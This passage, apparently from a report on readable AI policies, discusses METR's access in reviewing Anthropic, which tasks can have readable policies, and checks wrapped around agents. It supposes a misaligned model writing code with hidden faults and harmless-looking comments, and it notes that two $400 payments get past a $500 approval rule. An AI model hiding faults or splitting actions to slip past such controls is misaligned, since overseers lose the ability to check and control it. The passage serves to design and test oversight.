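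METR's experience also shows how much an outside review depends on access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material.

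Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can form their own views and judge the evaluators. This should be easy for most readable policies. A laboratory could release the full policy, the logged states, the planted faults and the readers' anonymous answers in a few small files. A company that considers its policy a trade secret could show it only to outside reviewers, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

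### Which systems can have a readable policy

All of this applies only where someone can write a readable policy that performs the task adequately. The best candidates are tasks with a few measured variables and a short list of actions, such as balancing a pole or controlling a traffic light. The failures on Seaquest suggest that such policies tend to be harder to write as the number of variables grows.

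A general-purpose AI agent is a much harder case. Its input may be a whole conversation or a folder of documents, and its possible actions include any text it can write. Nobody has a decision tree that does the same work. The network computes the agent's actions, and the agent's written reasoning can omit factors that affected them, so that reasoning is not a policy in the sense used here. Gyevnar and Towers note that even tests of action prediction become hard to run when there are many possible actions. Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, so nobody can fully establish it without interpretability. If they are right, readable policies will not meet the need for interpretability in the systems where it is greatest, and researchers will have to study the networks themselves.

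Language models can produce readable policies by writing them as code. If the finished program runs without the model, an engineer can inspect every instruction without having to understand the model. If the program calls a language model while it runs, for example to decide whether a message is urgent, that call is a neural part of the policy, and its output needs the same tests as a learned concept. Approval should apply to one fixed version of the program, because each rewrite produces a new policy.

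A capable but misaligned model might write a program whose fault is hard to see, with comments that make it look harmless. Decision trees mostly do not raise this problem, because tree-learning algorithms do not try to deceive the reader. A detection rate measured on accidental faults would not apply to deliberately hidden ones, so the planted faults should include some from a model that researchers have instructed to hide them, preferably one at least as capable as the model that writes the real code.

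Developers can also put a small readable policy around an unreadable system. For example, an office agent might run on a large neural network, while a separate program blocks any payment above $500 unless a person approves it. An engineer can check this program without understanding the network, but the four claims still apply. All payments must actually pass through the program, "payment" must cover gift cards and refunds, and staff must be able to predict what the program will block. A reader should also be able to find faults in the rule, such as that it lets the agent make two payments of $400 without approval.
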